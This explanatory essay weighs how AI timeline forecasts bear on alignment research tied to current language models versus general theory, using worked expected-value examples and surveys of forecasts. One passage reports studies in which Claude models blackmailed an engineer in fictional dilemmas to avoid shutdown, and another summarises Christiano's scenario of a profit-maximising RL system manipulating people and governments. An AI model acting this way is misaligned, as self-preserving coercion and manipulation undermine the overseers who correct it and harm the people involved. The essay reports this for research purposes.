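# How AI timelines change the value of alignment work tied to current models

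## What are AI timelines, and when is alignment work tied to current models?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Some alignment research studies today's language models, and some looks for results that would hold for any sufficiently powerful AI, regardless of who builds it or how they train it. How to divide effort between the two depends partly on forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. If it arrives soon, developers will probably build it much as they build AI now, but if it arrives in 2050 they may not. These forecasts are usually called "AI timelines", and a person's timeline is their probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive.

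"Transformative AI" means AI able to change civilisation. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives examples of where the threshold might fall, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chooses this threshold because it matters most for planning. Work that produces results before then can still affect how things go, but events will probably disrupt plans meant to finish later. The more familiar term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has become awkward to use in forecasts. A February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that existing systems already qualify, and Ord, who sets the bar higher, concedes that this is debatable.

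### Today's training paradigm

A training paradigm is the general recipe that leading developers use to build their systems. The current one has two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and so learns language, facts, and much about how people and fictional characters behave. In the second stage, developers train it on example conversations and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scores well. The score may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

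Today's method of building language models is recent. Vedder's short history of them in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* treats network design as mostly secondary since GPT-2 in 2019, with later changes coming in training objectives, data and scale. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. The probability that today's paradigm is still in use when transformative AI arrives, or "persistence" for short, therefore depends heavily on the arrival date.

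### How much a result depends on current models

Alignment research is paradigm-specific, or tied to current models, when its results depend on today's paradigm. General theory is research meant to hold for any powerful AI. Few projects are entirely one or the other, since a result can depend on some parts of the paradigm and not others. To judge how paradigm-specific a result is, it helps to ask how much of the paradigm developers could replace before the result stopped being true.

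*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work closely tied to current models. Anthropic, where the researchers work, had earlier found that its Claude 4 models and other companies' models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to know what extra training would stop this. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant meets a similar temptation and resists it. The rate of misconduct on their tests fell from 22% to 15%, a small drop given how closely the training resembled the tests. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

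Then they tried training data less like the test, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Three million tokens of this data achieved the same improvement as roughly 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts, and the resulting model also behaved better on a broader alignment assessment. In a separate experiment, they trained on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

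Kutasov and colleagues explain these results in terms of pretraining. They think that where safety training has left a gap, Claude falls back on expectations about how AIs behave, which it absorbed from text, a lot of it science fiction, and that the new stories shift those expectations. They also found that documents taught the constitution better than chats with the same content did, probably because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents. An AI that had never read human writing would have no such expectations to shift, so the percentages would mean very little to its developers. The broader lesson, that teaching reasons generalises better than drilling behaviour, might carry over to a different kind of AI, but the evidence for it here comes entirely from one family of language models.

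Reinforcement learning (RL) is older than language models and could remain in use after them, so a theory of RL is more likely to still apply if the way AI is built changes. Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose the beginnings of one in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a collaboration between Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They study why some traits of a model become more common during RL and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, expresses those pressures as measurable quantities, and they tested it on a range of models and RL set-ups.

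The flavour of this kind of mathematics is easiest to see in a neighbouring paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its standard form, for a trait *z* and reproductive success *w* (a bar marks an average),

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection, by which a trait spreads if those who have more of it leave more copies. The second is transmission, the change in the trait between parent and copy. In RL, reward plays roughly the role of reproductive success. One experiment trained a language model for 20 steps of RL on school maths problems, with the transmission term removed, and tracked internal features that were initially positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated with reward. A feature's initial correlation was associated with the direction in which it changed, but the size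 and course of the change varied between features.

The Price equation is a mathematical identity that holds for anything that varies and gets copied at different rates. It would still apply if developers abandoned language models, although the correlations measured in those models would not. Some conclusions in this area also look fairly applicable to other kinds of systems. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied RL makes a system more likely to end up reasoning about how to get reward, rather than learning behaviours that happen to earn it. With enough variety, such reasoning comes to dominate however rare it is at the start. A developer who had abandoned language models but kept RL would still want to know whether this is true of real systems.

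*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) presents a theory of what kinds of agents are produced by deep RL, which is reinforcement learning with a neural network as the learner. According to the theory, training should move from simple policies with high regret (a large shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex policies with low regret. In experiments in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, regret dropped in sharp steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. The theory depends on using a neural network and adjusting it in a particular way, but it doesn't depend on language.

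The most general work is mathematics about agents of any kind. The classic example is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions (one is that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), then the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The agent can be a person, a company or a machine of any design.

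*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) is an example of theory near this end. It models a "lineage", a population of copies of one agent that all follow the same policy. In each generation, every copy faces the same situation *s*, drawn from a finite set, and must choose between two objectives without knowing which one selection will reward. A function *f(s)* between 0 and 1 describes how the lineage makes this choice. The copies inherit *f*, and selection favours the *f* that gives the fastest long-run growth.

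That can differ from the *f* that does best in a typical generation, as a stripped-down case makes clear. Let *f* be the share of copies that pursue the first objective. Suppose that selection rewards this objective with probability *p*, and that copies who chose the unrewarded objective leave no successors. Long-run growth is then, up to a constant,

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

which is largest at *f = p*. With *p* = 0.7, a lineage whose copies all pursue the first objective does best in seven generations out of ten, on average, and goes extinct the first time the reward switches. A lineage that splits 70 to 30 survives. No neural network appears anywhere in this argument, so no change in how developers build neural networks can refute it. On the other hand, nobody can read a training procedure off the formula either. Someone would first have to establish what *f* corresponds to inside a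 real system and how to change it.

### Why the median of a timeline misleads

People usually state timelines as a single year, which leaves out most of the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for predicting short timelines, publishes his full probability distribution, which Ord discussed in March 2026. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year is 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

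Ord splits the same distribution by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. That is a much wider spread than anyone would infer from hearing "2030", which suggests something like 2029 to 2031. A plan built around the most likely term would suit a scenario to which Kokotajlo gave about a one-in-three chance.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape and is wider. His median is 2038, his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100 years, and he puts about a one-in-five chance on the next five years. So he can say that transformative AI may well be very close and also that it is probably more than a decade off. He suspects that a fair amount of the public quarrel over timelines consists of people describing different parts of much the same curve. (He draws advice for planners from this as well, which belongs to the question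 of how a whole field should divide its effort.)

Kokotajlo and Ord are forecasting different events, so the gap between 2030 and 2038 doesn't cleanly measure how far they disagree. Kokotajlo's forecast is about AI's ability to do desk work. Ord's requires AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Nearly every comparison of timelines has this problem. Most of the figures below come from Forethought. John Schulman's comes from *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, an interview that Patel published in September 2026, as reported in Chinese by 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远*.

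| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (early 2025) | AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | AI ahead of top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | Perhaps 3 to 4 years from September 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 |
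| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns on the job as well as a human, for any white-collar work | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038 |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Some of the spread in these forecasts reflects real disagreement rather than different definitions. Erdil's median for automating remote work is 15 years later than Kokotajlo's for matching top experts at nearly everything, even though automating remote work sounds, if anything, like a lower bar.

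### Forecasts up to December 2026

Timelines have shortened a great deal over the longer run. In five years, the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5. Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers shortened less sharply, by about 30% between 2022 and 2023, and their 80% intervals still ranged from years to centuries.

The most closely documented recent changes come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo. It uses narrower milestones than transformative AI, such as the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. Much of the reasoning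 relied on the time horizon, a measure by the evaluation group METR of the length of coding task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a steady four months per doubling, that second revision alone brings the forecast forward by about half a year.

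In August, the group acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added a method they preferred, based on how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, and their timelines became slightly shorter.

Forecasts changed much more in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the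 most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November forecast deserves weight because the forecasters track the evidence closely and have revised their timelines in both directions before. But it relies on one estimate with a wide range, and Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks one is likely should expect a later date. And a superhuman AI researcher is only a step towards transformative AI. Still, Kokotajlo's distribution would probably be earlier now than it was in March.

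In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts like these in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18.

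Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved maths problem like the Millennium Prize problems. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the score reached 94% by September. He attributes his early errors partly to hedging between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, which continued.

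This record is a reason to shift a timeline earlier, but it is hard to say by how much. Todd scored forecasts of measures such as benchmarks and revenue, while forecasts of transformative AI can't be scored yet. Even if AI passes a benchmark three years earlier than forecast, we don't know how many further abilities are still missing. The cautious forecasters were also right on some questions. Most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. That is relevant evidence for a threshold like Ord's, which concerns AI's effects on the world.

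The aggressive forecasts have also been wrong at times. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that quantitative measures of progress were moving at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. By November, however, METR's estimate of the speed-up from AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

### Takeoff speed

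A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some threshold. Takeoff speed, a separate forecast, is how fast AI improves once it is near human level. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo defined takeoff as the period from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans. Kokotajlo's median forecasts at the time were that takeoff would start in 2029 and last about one year. Lifland's were the early 2030s and about two years.

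An early date doesn't have to mean a fast takeoff. When the two of them projected the *AI 2027* scenario forward at the slower pace they had observed, and allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they got a takeoff lasting from mid 2028 to mid 2030. It starts sooner than Kokotajlo's median at the time and takes twice as long. For alignment researchers, the timeline determines how long they can work with systems weaker than themselves, and the length of the takeoff determines how long they can work with systems about as capable as they are, before those systems become far more capable.

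## How does the arrival date of powerful AI change what a research project is worth?

An alignment project is useful only if researchers finish it before transformative AI arrives and the result applies to the AI that developers have built by then. A later arrival gives slow projects more time to finish, but it also gives developers more time to drop the methods behind current models, which makes work tied to those models less likely to apply.

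### The expected-value sum

To weigh the two effects, go through the possible arrival dates one at a time, ask what the project would be worth if AI came on that date, and multiply by how likely the date is. Added up, this comes to

V = Σ P(t) · F(t) · A(t) · B

where P(t) is the probability that transformative AI arrives in *t* years, F(t) is the chance that researchers finish the project by then, A(t) is the chance that the result still applies, and B is how much good it does if so.

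For a project that depends entirely on today's paradigm, A(t) can't be higher than persistence, so it falls as *t* grows. For general theory, A(t) should be roughly flat, but still below 100% because a theorem about idealised agents may not describe any system that anyone builds.

The sum simplifies by counting a project as worthless until it is complete, which undervalues theory. It also gives B the same value at every date, although an hour of work may do more good if AI comes early and few people have worked on the problem, because of diminishing returns. Comparing two projects is only fair if they need similar resources.

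### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that powerful AI will arrive in exactly 2, 7 or 20 years, and that developers replace the training paradigm at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. The probability that the current paradigm persists for *t* years is then exp(−0.1t), which is 82% for 2 years, 50% for 7 and 14% for 20.

One project is tied to current models, and researchers can finish it immediately. The other is a general theory that has a 2% chance of being ready within 2 years, 15% within 7 and 50% within 20. Once finished, the theory has an 80% chance of applying to powerful AI, regardless of when that AI arrives. To begin with, let both projects have a payoff of 1.

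Someone with short timelines might put 60% on 2 years, 30% on 7 and 10% on 20. The tied project then scores

0.6 × 0.819 + 0.3 × 0.497 + 0.1 × 0.135 ≈ 0.65

and the theory project scores

0.8 × (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.50) ≈ 0.086

So theory is the better choice only if its payoff is more than 7.6 times as large as the tied project's. That requirement is demanding but not impossible, since a theory covering any powerful AI could be worth far more than a fix for one family of models. Three quarters of the tied project's score comes from the 2-year case, while nearly half of the theory project's comes from the 20-year case, to which this person gives only a 10% chance.

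Swapping the probabilities, so that 2 years gets 10% and 20 years gets 60%, lowers the tied project's value to 0.31 and raises theory's to 0.28. If developers also replace paradigms at 0.3 a year instead of 0.1, the tied project's value drops to 0.09, far below theory's.

| Chance of arrival in 2 / 7 / 20 years | Replacement rate per year | Tied project | Theory project | Theory wins if its payoff is more than |
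|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.086 | 7.6 times the tied project's |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.086 | 4.3 times |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 1.1 times |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 times |

Persistence matters as much here as the arrival date. Going from short to long timelines roughly halves the tied project's score, and on long timelines, tripling the replacement rate cuts it by 70%. Someone with long timelines needs both numbers to make this choice, but people debate replacement rates much less than arrival dates.

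How precisely someone needs to estimate a paradigm's persistence depends on the timeline. With equal payoffs and long timelines, the ranking flips when the rate of paradigm change is about 0.113 a year. The choice then depends on whether the paradigm has an even chance of lasting 6.9 years or 6.1, a difference nobody can estimate. On the short timeline, theory wins only if the rate is nearly 1 a year, meaning that a typical paradigm lasts less than nine months. Someone confident that AI will arrive very soon can therefore choose correctly with only a rough estimate of persistence.

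### Christiano's case for "prosaic" alignment

The idea goes back to a November 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. In it, he discussed "prosaic AGI", meaning AI that can replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it using existing techniques, more computing power and a lot of adjustment, and he thought they would most likely use reinforcement learning.

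That worried him because RL is good at maximising anything a computer can easily measure, but nobody knew how to use it to carry out what people actually want. He gave the example of a company run by an RL system that maximises profit. A powerful enough system might outcompete human organisations, partly by manipulating people and influencing governments, and the company's shareholders would benefit only while they could control it. People had appealing ideas for preventing this, but nobody could have written them as code.

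Christiano argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He put the chance of building it at more than 10%, because he knew of no convincing argument against it and because learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had for 30 years done surprisingly well against approaches that required understanding how to think. He thought guessing AGI's design decades ahead was hard but not hopeless, since someone in 1990 who was forced to write down a concrete way for AGI to work could easily have given the same cluster of methods a 10 to 20% chance.

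He expected the work to remain partly useful even if prosaic AGI never came, because whatever developers built instead would probably use many of the same techniques and raise some of the same problems.

Christiano argued that if powerful AI arrives relatively soon, it is much more likely to be prosaic, because there will have been little time for new ideas. He also thought that alignment research matters more in exactly those cases. He guessed that an hour of it is perhaps 10 times as important if AI comes within 15 years as if it comes later. He called this a simple heuristic based on diminishing returns, but a multiplier anywhere near that size has a large effect. In the invented example, multiplying the payoffs in the 2-year and 7-year cases by 10 would widen the tied project's lead on long timelines from 1.1 times to 3.9 times.

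#### How much does it help to know the design?

An obvious reply is that nobody should work on aligning a system before knowing what it will look like. Christiano answered with a bound. Take the extreme case, in which each possible design needs a completely different approach to alignment. Without knowing the design, you can still work on the likeliest one, and your effort is useful with that design's probability. Knowing in advance would make it useful for certain. So knowledge of the design speeds up the work by at most

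1 / (probability of the likeliest design)

If the most likely design has a 50% chance, that is a factor of two. He thought the details most likely to be critical were large-scale decisions about architecture, which have relatively few options, so the factor shouldn't be enormous.

A reader asked whether the formula should use the *least* likely design instead. Suppose three designs have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a group divides its effort in the same proportions. If the 20% design arrives, only a fifth of the work was useful, and advance knowledge would have multiplied the useful work by five. Christiano replied that he meant the first extra unit of effort, which would go to the likeliest design, and he agreed that someone unlucky could do far worse than the bound suggests. The bound therefore applies to expected value for one person choosing what to do next. For a project tied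 to today's paradigm, the probability in the denominator is the chance that the paradigm persists. At 50% the project loses half its value, and at 5% the bound allows a 20-fold loss, so the argument is reassuring only when persistence is fairly likely.

#### MIRI's objection

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long worked on the theory of alignment, thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed building an aligned AI would most likely require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if developers reached AGI without it.

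Christiano thought it unreasonable to be confident that the problem couldn't be solved, because such a claim has to rule out every possible solution, and the arguments for it were nowhere near rigorous enough to do that. If the problem was infeasible, he wanted to find out, because people would then know that alignment research couldn't catch up quickly once prosaic AGI existed, and that avoiding a catastrophe would take coordination among developers. Strong evidence of infeasibility might also be the only thing that would persuade AI researchers to build AI differently.

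The invented example gives a rough idea of how strong the first reply is. Suppose the tied project has only some chance of working at all, so we multiply its score by that chance. On the short timeline with slow replacement and equal payoffs, theory scores higher only if the chance is below 13%, so you would have to be fairly sure of MIRI's view to switch. On the long timeline, theory scores higher if the chance is below 89%, so ordinary doubt about the tied project is enough to justify switching.

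A later version of the objection is harder to answer this way. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, some aspects of a system's design will have to rely on a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. If so, a result that holds for weaker models could fail on a dangerous one even if developers built both the same way. A(t) would then be lower than persistence, perhaps by a lot, and Christiano's argument from early arrival would not raise it.

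Christiano's 2016 essay recommended work on current methods. Those methods changed in 2017, when transformers, the network design behind today's language models, appeared. But learning from human feedback, his own speciality, became part of how developers train chatbots. This is only one case, and a favourable one, but it supports his claim that work on one generation of systems can carry over to the next.

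### Does the date predict the architecture?

Christiano assumed that powerful AI would probably resemble current AI if it arrived early. In August 2022, users of the forum LessWrong examined this assumption under a post by alignment researcher John Wentworth, *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2022). Wentworth argued that timelines should affect the choice of research only when they are very short.

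Daniel Paleka objected that whether powerful AI arrives within 10 years or in 10 to 30 is "very correlated" with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. His example was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Methods developed for transformers might fail completely on another architecture for reasons unrelated to deception. Of Anthropic's 2022 interpretability results, he thought only the work on superposition might generalise. Superposition is the idea that a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

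Wentworth agreed that it matters a great deal whether roughly current architectures "take off" first. But he regarded this as a separate question from when AI arrives, and thought most people making timelines would do more useful work by studying it directly. He accepted that the two are correlated, but thought that which architecture succeeds first influences the arrival date, not the other way round.

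Adam Jermyn disagreed in part. He pointed out that there can be several routes to AGI, and that how fast developers move along each one affects which gets there first. If humanity permanently lost the ability to make chips tomorrow, he would expect AGI much later, for a reason unrelated to the architecture he had favoured. He would then also change his mind about the architecture, because researchers would have time to discover designs that are more efficient in theory but far from usable today. Wentworth had already said he would probably accept a narrower claim, that the time current architectures need to take off helps determine whether they come first.

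For someone choosing a project, the correlation is enough. A(t) is the probability that the result applies, given that AI arrives in *t* years, and you can estimate it without knowing what causes what. Wentworth is right, though, that direct evidence about the architecture is better when you can get it. If you knew which architecture would come first, also knowing the date wouldn't change your estimate of A, but the date would still determine whether slow work gets finished in time.

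Paleka's correlation disappears if current methods have a constant chance *a* per year of producing transformative AI and all other methods together have a constant chance *b*. Current methods then come first with probability a/(a + b), whether AI arrives next year or in 2060. The date is informative only if the rates change. As another invented example, suppose current methods have a 10% chance each year until 2032 and 2% afterwards, while other methods go from 1% to 4%. If AI arrives before 2032, it is about 91% likely to come from current methods, compared with 33% if it arrives later.

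The rates probably do change in roughly this way. Developers are increasing the computing power behind language models very fast, which they can't do forever, and new methods take time to invent. *Foom and Doom 1*, a LessWrong post, argues that powerful AI will come from a brain-like algorithm that nobody has found yet. One commenter said that the success of language models is the only reason anyone has very short timelines, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm in the next 5 or 10 years. Another answered that a training run using about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost roughly $200,000 at the time and should cost about $30,000 five years later, so researchers could afford to try many other approaches. On those grounds alone, though, that commenter wouldn't put the chance of a much better paradigm in the next ten years above about 25%.

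Forecasters' dates follow the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, matches positions on method with the dates they imply. People who think incremental improvements to current architectures will suffice expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it needs targeted innovations expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. The categories are idealised, and they describe what people believe, which isn't independent evidence that the world works this way. But they suggest that Wentworth had the direction right for forecasters, who often seem to derive their dates from their views about methods.

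Anyone filling in the sum can easily take an early date from one forecaster and a low persistence from another, and end up with a combination that neither believes.

### How likely are current methods to last?

AI has changed paradigms before. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Computing Research Association (CRA), 2025) lists symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems and statistical machine learning among the earlier ones. That history justifies keeping persistence below 1 over a few decades, but it is weak evidence about the next five years.

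#### A rule of thumb from age

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander makes a crude estimate of when the next AI paradigm will arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the best guess for something that has lasted *n* years is that it will last about *n* more. Transformers and language models are nine years old, so he expects the next paradigm of that importance in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within five.

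A 25% chance in three years is equivalent to a constant rate of just under 0.1 a year, the slower rate in the invented example. But Alexander's figures fit a curve in which the chance of lasting another *t* years is n/(n + t). For language models, that gives 82% after 2 years, 56% after 7 and 31% after 20, whereas a constant rate leaves only 14% after 20. Using this curve instead of the constant rate raises the tied project's score on the long timeline from 0.31 to 0.44, so it beats theory by a wider margin.

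Under the same rule, making a result slightly more general raises its score more on the long timeline than on the short one. On the long timeline, a result that needs only deep learning, and no particular kind of network, would score 0.56, compared with 0.44 for one about language models, a gain of 29%. On the short timeline the gain is 14%. Work can also depend on something more specific than language models, such as chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Alexander dates chain of thought to 2024, so by this rule work that relies on it has an even chance of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of lasting seven.

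The exact figures don't deserve much weight. Lindy's law uses no information about AI except its age, and Alexander expects new paradigms to come sooner than it predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly do research itself. The replacement rate probably isn't smooth either. He points out that developers have little reason to risk a switch while language models keep improving with scale, but that if the models stopped improving, companies would quickly try whatever alternatives were available. Persistence would then stay high until current methods stalled, and fall sharply afterward.

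#### Google DeepMind's assumption

The first of five core assumptions in Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that the current paradigm will continue. The plan gives evidence for this up to 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and an analysis cited in the plan found that runs with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4 should be technically feasible by 2030. Companies have also spent heavily on hardware and skills that suit current methods, which would make it hard for a newcomer to catch up, and DeepMind's researchers saw no mature alternative that showed similar promise.

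DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put into practice whenever they needed it. It reasons that if current methods might produce highly capable AI, there has to be a plan for that case. It acknowledges that if current methods stall, much of the research loses its relevance, but the danger also recedes because AI stops becoming more capable. If a new paradigm takes over, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate and DeepMind will have to fundamentally rethink its approach. The chance of a new paradigm matters more to the plan than the chance of a stall, because only a new paradigm would leave people facing dangerous AI with the wrong tools.

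DeepMind defines the current paradigm broadly, to include scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding more efficient algorithms. Developers could give up transformers, or even language models, and stay within it. So an argument that the paradigm will last to 2030 is much weaker support for a project tied to today's language models, such as a study of what Claude absorbed from science fiction. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a related distinction between evolutions of the current paradigm, some of which will be necessary for human-level AI, and true shifts, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. It describes the shifts as near impossible to predict, which is a reason for caution about every number in this area.

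#### What researchers estimate

In early 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 AI researchers whether scaling up language models would achieve AGI. In this survey, the best known on the question, 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weak long-term planning, the inability to learn continuously, and the lack of a structured memory for past events among their reasons.

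The survey doesn't imply that persistence is about 24%, because the question was about scaling up. A system that adds better memory and a lot more RL to a language model could count as proving the sceptics right while leaving most work on current models relevant. The survey is also old for this field, and doubts about reasoning look especially outdated. A commenter under *Foom and Doom 1* reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model failed more than 95% of the time when asked to prove something nontrivial. That was before the mathematical results of 2026, though those don't settle whether the same methods can produce systems that learn continuously on the job.

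Individual estimates vary widely. In a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025), Thane Ruthenis gave about a 20% chance that language models scale to a transformative technology. Another participant in the debate guessed in 2025 that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is a 65% chance that language models, including ones trained further by RL, will have been the key paradigm. That person hadn't thought it through very carefully and could imagine settling anywhere from 30% to 90%.

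The 65% happens to fit the worked example. If arrival were equally likely at any point between mid 2025 and 2035, a constant replacement rate of 0.1 a year would give an average persistence of almost exactly 65%. Ruthenis's 20% has no date attached, so it isn't directly comparable. If persistence were 20% at every date, the tied project would score 0.2, which is more than twice theory's score on the short timeline and somewhat less than theory's score on the long one. Someone who gives language models only a 20% chance will usually also have long timelines, and so should lean towards theory.

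The answer also depends on how powerful the AI in question is. The person who gave 65% for AGI gave only about 30% for superintelligence coming basically from scaled-up language models. Those figures are compatible if language models automate AI research and then help invent their own replacement. In that case, work on current models would apply to the systems that do the research but might not apply to the ones they build. DeepMind's plan relies on already aligned AI systems to do much of the work of aligning their successors.

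#### Setting persistence beside real forecasts

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, expected AGI to arrive. The survey counted an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put a 25% chance on the date being 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier, with a median of 2050.

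At a replacement rate of 0.1 a year, persistence would be 27% in 2039, 9% in 2050 and 2% in 2065. Alexander's slower curve gives 41%, 27% and 19%. Kokotajlo's median forecast in March 2026 was 2030, when persistence would be between 67% and 70% by either method.

The panel's dates are probably too late. Its median expert expected the best AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured a model at just over 3 hours before the survey closed. Todd found that AI experts have underestimated progress elsewhere too. Still, the panel shows that many well-informed people expect powerful AI to arrive when today's training methods may be long gone. Anyone who shares their dates and still works on current models is relying on something other than those methods lasting, such as Christiano's hope that much of the work will carry over to whatever comes next.

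## Should work aimed at an early arrival count for more than its probability?

The expected-value sum gives a finished project the same payoff B at every arrival date, which is probably wrong. If transformative AI arrives in three years, the people working on alignment now will have done a large share of the work finished in time. If it arrives in 30 years, most of the work will come from people who haven't started yet, and one more project today adds little to the total. An unlikely early arrival can therefore deserve more effort than its probability alone would suggest.

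Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does in a given scenario, regardless of how likely that scenario is. Christiano guessed that an hour of work has about 10 times as much leverage if AI comes within 15 years. A year earlier, Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) had broken the question into parts that people could estimate separately.

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compared a "soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" one, in which it arrives in 20 to 70 years. He was writing about AI safety work in general, but he noted that the date affects which kind of work makes sense. People preparing for an early arrival may have to make assumptions about what the AI will be like in order to solve at least some cases. With more time, a comprehensive approach might be better. This choice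 resembles the one between work on current models and general theory.

### Why returns diminish

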